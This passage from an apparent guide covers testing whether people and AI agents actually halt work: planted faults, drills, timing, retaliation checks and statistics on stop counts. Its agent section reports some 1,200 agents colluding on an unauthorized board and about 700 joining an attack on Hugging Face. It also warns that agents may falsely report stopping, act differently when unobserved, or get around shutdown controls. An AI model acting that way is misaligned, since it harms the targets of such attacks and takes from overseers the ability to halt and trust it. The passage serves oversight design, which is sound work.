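Each loss needs a different remedy. The three faults that nobody noticed may call for better information on the screen, particularly if staff show automation bias. The two that people noticed but didn't stop are a reason to ask about supervisors, deadlines and fear of punishment. Whoever maintains the software needs to explain why the last stop came too late. The employer will have to get these numbers partly from interviews, and some people would rather say they missed a fault than admit they kept quiet about it. Silence is therefore probably a bigger problem than the table suggests.

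Finally, the employer has to count how many sound outputs staff stopped during the same period, because a team could catch all 30 faults by stopping everything. As the earlier workload example showed, even a small share of needless stops can take up most of reviewers' time.

### Unannounced drills and response times

A drill can test the people who receive the stop, whereas a planted fault mainly tests the person who sees the output. The employer might arrange for a trainee or an agency worker to call a halt for a plausible reason, such as a reading that conflicts with the AI recommendation. An observer then notes whether the supervisor stops the work, argues or carries on. The caller should be junior, because most supervisors will listen to a senior engineer. Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, when the duty controller may be harder to reach.

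Everyone running the drill needs an agreed phrase that means the danger is real, in case something goes wrong and others think it is part of the drill. The employer shouldn't run a live drill where halting work could cause harm. A chemical plant can use a simulator instead, and a hospital can practice with an invented patient. Afterward, someone should tell the supervisor that it was a drill and how it went.

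Planted faults and drills can also show how long each stage of a stop takes. Timing has to start when the bad output becomes visible. At Davis station, timing from the transit employee's arrival would have left out most of the 20 minutes.

Suppose a company holds payments for 40 minutes before sending them and runs ten tests with planted faults. The stops take 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 52 minutes, the last because the night controller's phone is off. The average is 13.7 minutes, well under the 40-minute hold, but the tenth payment would still have gone out. The company should report the slowest time along with the average, and give the night controller a backup.

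### Checking that an AI agent has stopped

An AI agent that replies "I have stopped" may have left work running elsewhere. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the organization tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any systems and have ceased all activity.

The article calls for testing agents together because of OpenAI's July incident. Around 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Testing the agents one at a time could have missed what they could do as a group.

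A company could run such a drill with harmless tasks. It might ask a team of agents to hand one job to another agent, schedule a second for midnight, put a third in an outside company's queue and leave a fourth half finished. Each job would carry a unique label so that staff could search for it later. After ordering the stop, staff would check several things:

- Do the agents' old passwords and digital keys still work anywhere?
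- Has every agent that received a delegated job stopped working on it?
- Is anything still waiting in a schedule or queue, including the outside company's?
- Does any labeled job appear in the records after the stop?

Staff have to keep watching until after midnight, since the scheduled job would look inactive until then. They should also rely on records that the agents can't alter. If 11 of 12 jobs end but the last one runs at midnight, the company has failed the drill, because in real work that job could be the payment somebody was trying to stop.

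According to the article, organizations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. No drill can make them that certain, because an agent that obeys in a drill might behave differently when it has more to gain. Perez also warns that a capable agent may anticipate an attempt to stop it and find a way around the control. The drill should therefore include cutting off the agents' access from outside, which doesn't depend on their obedience. The company should repeat the drill after each update and whenever it connects the agents to a new system.

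### What happens to people who stop

Coworkers will watch what happens to someone who stops a job. The employer can track everyone who calls a stop, including contractors, for at least a year afterward. It should compare their pay, shifts, ratings, promotions and departures with those of people in similar jobs. For agency workers, it should also check for requests to replace them.

Suppose 20 people called a stop last year and six of them have since left, while 12% of their colleagues in similar jobs left over the same period. At the colleagues' rate, two or three of the 20 would have left, and six or more would leave by chance only about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to have someone other than their former managers interview all six. It doesn't prove retaliation, because people who already planned to leave may have felt freer to speak up.

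A reassuring comparison can also mislead if only well-liked senior staff dare to stop work, because their careers may go well while everyone else stays quiet. The employer should therefore check who stops work as well as what happens to them afterward. If a third of the staff are contractors but none of them has called a stop in two years, they probably don't believe the written promise to protect them.

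### When nobody stops anything

To judge whether a quarter without any stops is good news, managers need an estimate of how many to expect. Suppose an AI system makes 2,000 recommendations a quarter, and a review of past cases suggests that one in 320 deserves a stop, or about 6.25 a quarter. If staff stop 80% of these, as they did with the planted faults, the employer should expect five justified stops a quarter.

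The actual number will vary. If such cases arise independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing no stops in a quarter as *e*^(−5), or about 0.7%. A quarter with no stops would therefore be a strong sign that something is wrong with the estimate, the records or people's willingness to stop work. Even if staff stop work in only 63% of the cases, the low end of the earlier interval, the chance is about 2%. But a small team that expects one justified stop a quarter has a 37% chance of seeing none, so a quarter without stops is only weak evidence of a problem.

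Faults in AI systems often don't arise independently, because one bad update can cause many at once. Suppose half of all quarters have a bad update that leads to ten justified stops, and the other half have no faults. The average is still five stops a quarter, but half the quarters would have none even if everyone used the authority properly. The employer should check when past faults occurred before relying on the 0.7%.

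The missing stops may also have happened without anyone recording them. The water utility's crews stopped work constantly but didn't think of these stops as safety decisions, so a count of formal safety stops could have missed nearly all of them. Before concluding that staff are afraid to stop work, the employer should search the software's records for outputs that people rejected, corrected or passed to a colleague.

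### Why a quota spoils the measure

A manager who finds no stops might order each team to make five a quarter. The teams will then make five, whether or not anyone feels free to stop the work that matters. The manager will also lose the useful warning that a count of zero gave, because frightened teams will now report the same number as confident ones.

The quota also affects which outputs people stop. The easiest way to meet it is to hold a small invoice on a slow afternoon, which annoys nobody, while the large payment that the finance director is waiting for still goes through. Reviewers then have to deal with five holds that nobody believed in, and may take the next real one less seriously. A limit on stops, or a bonus for having few, instead encourages people to hide them.

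Curtis's proposed go-around target avoids the worst of this problem. It applies to the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around, and flight data can identify unstable approaches whether or not the crew reports them, so pilots can't meet the target by abandoning stable ones. But the target might still push a crew to go around when landing would be safer, which is another reason to set realistic limits first.

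Planted faults have a similar advantage, because the employer knows how many there were. It could set a target for staff to stop at least 80% of them and no more than 2% of sound outputs, so a team that held everything would miss the second part. The results can still be misleading if colleagues warn each other about the planted faults or a manager arranges for easy ones. Someone outside the department should choose the faults, and nobody's pay should depend on the result.
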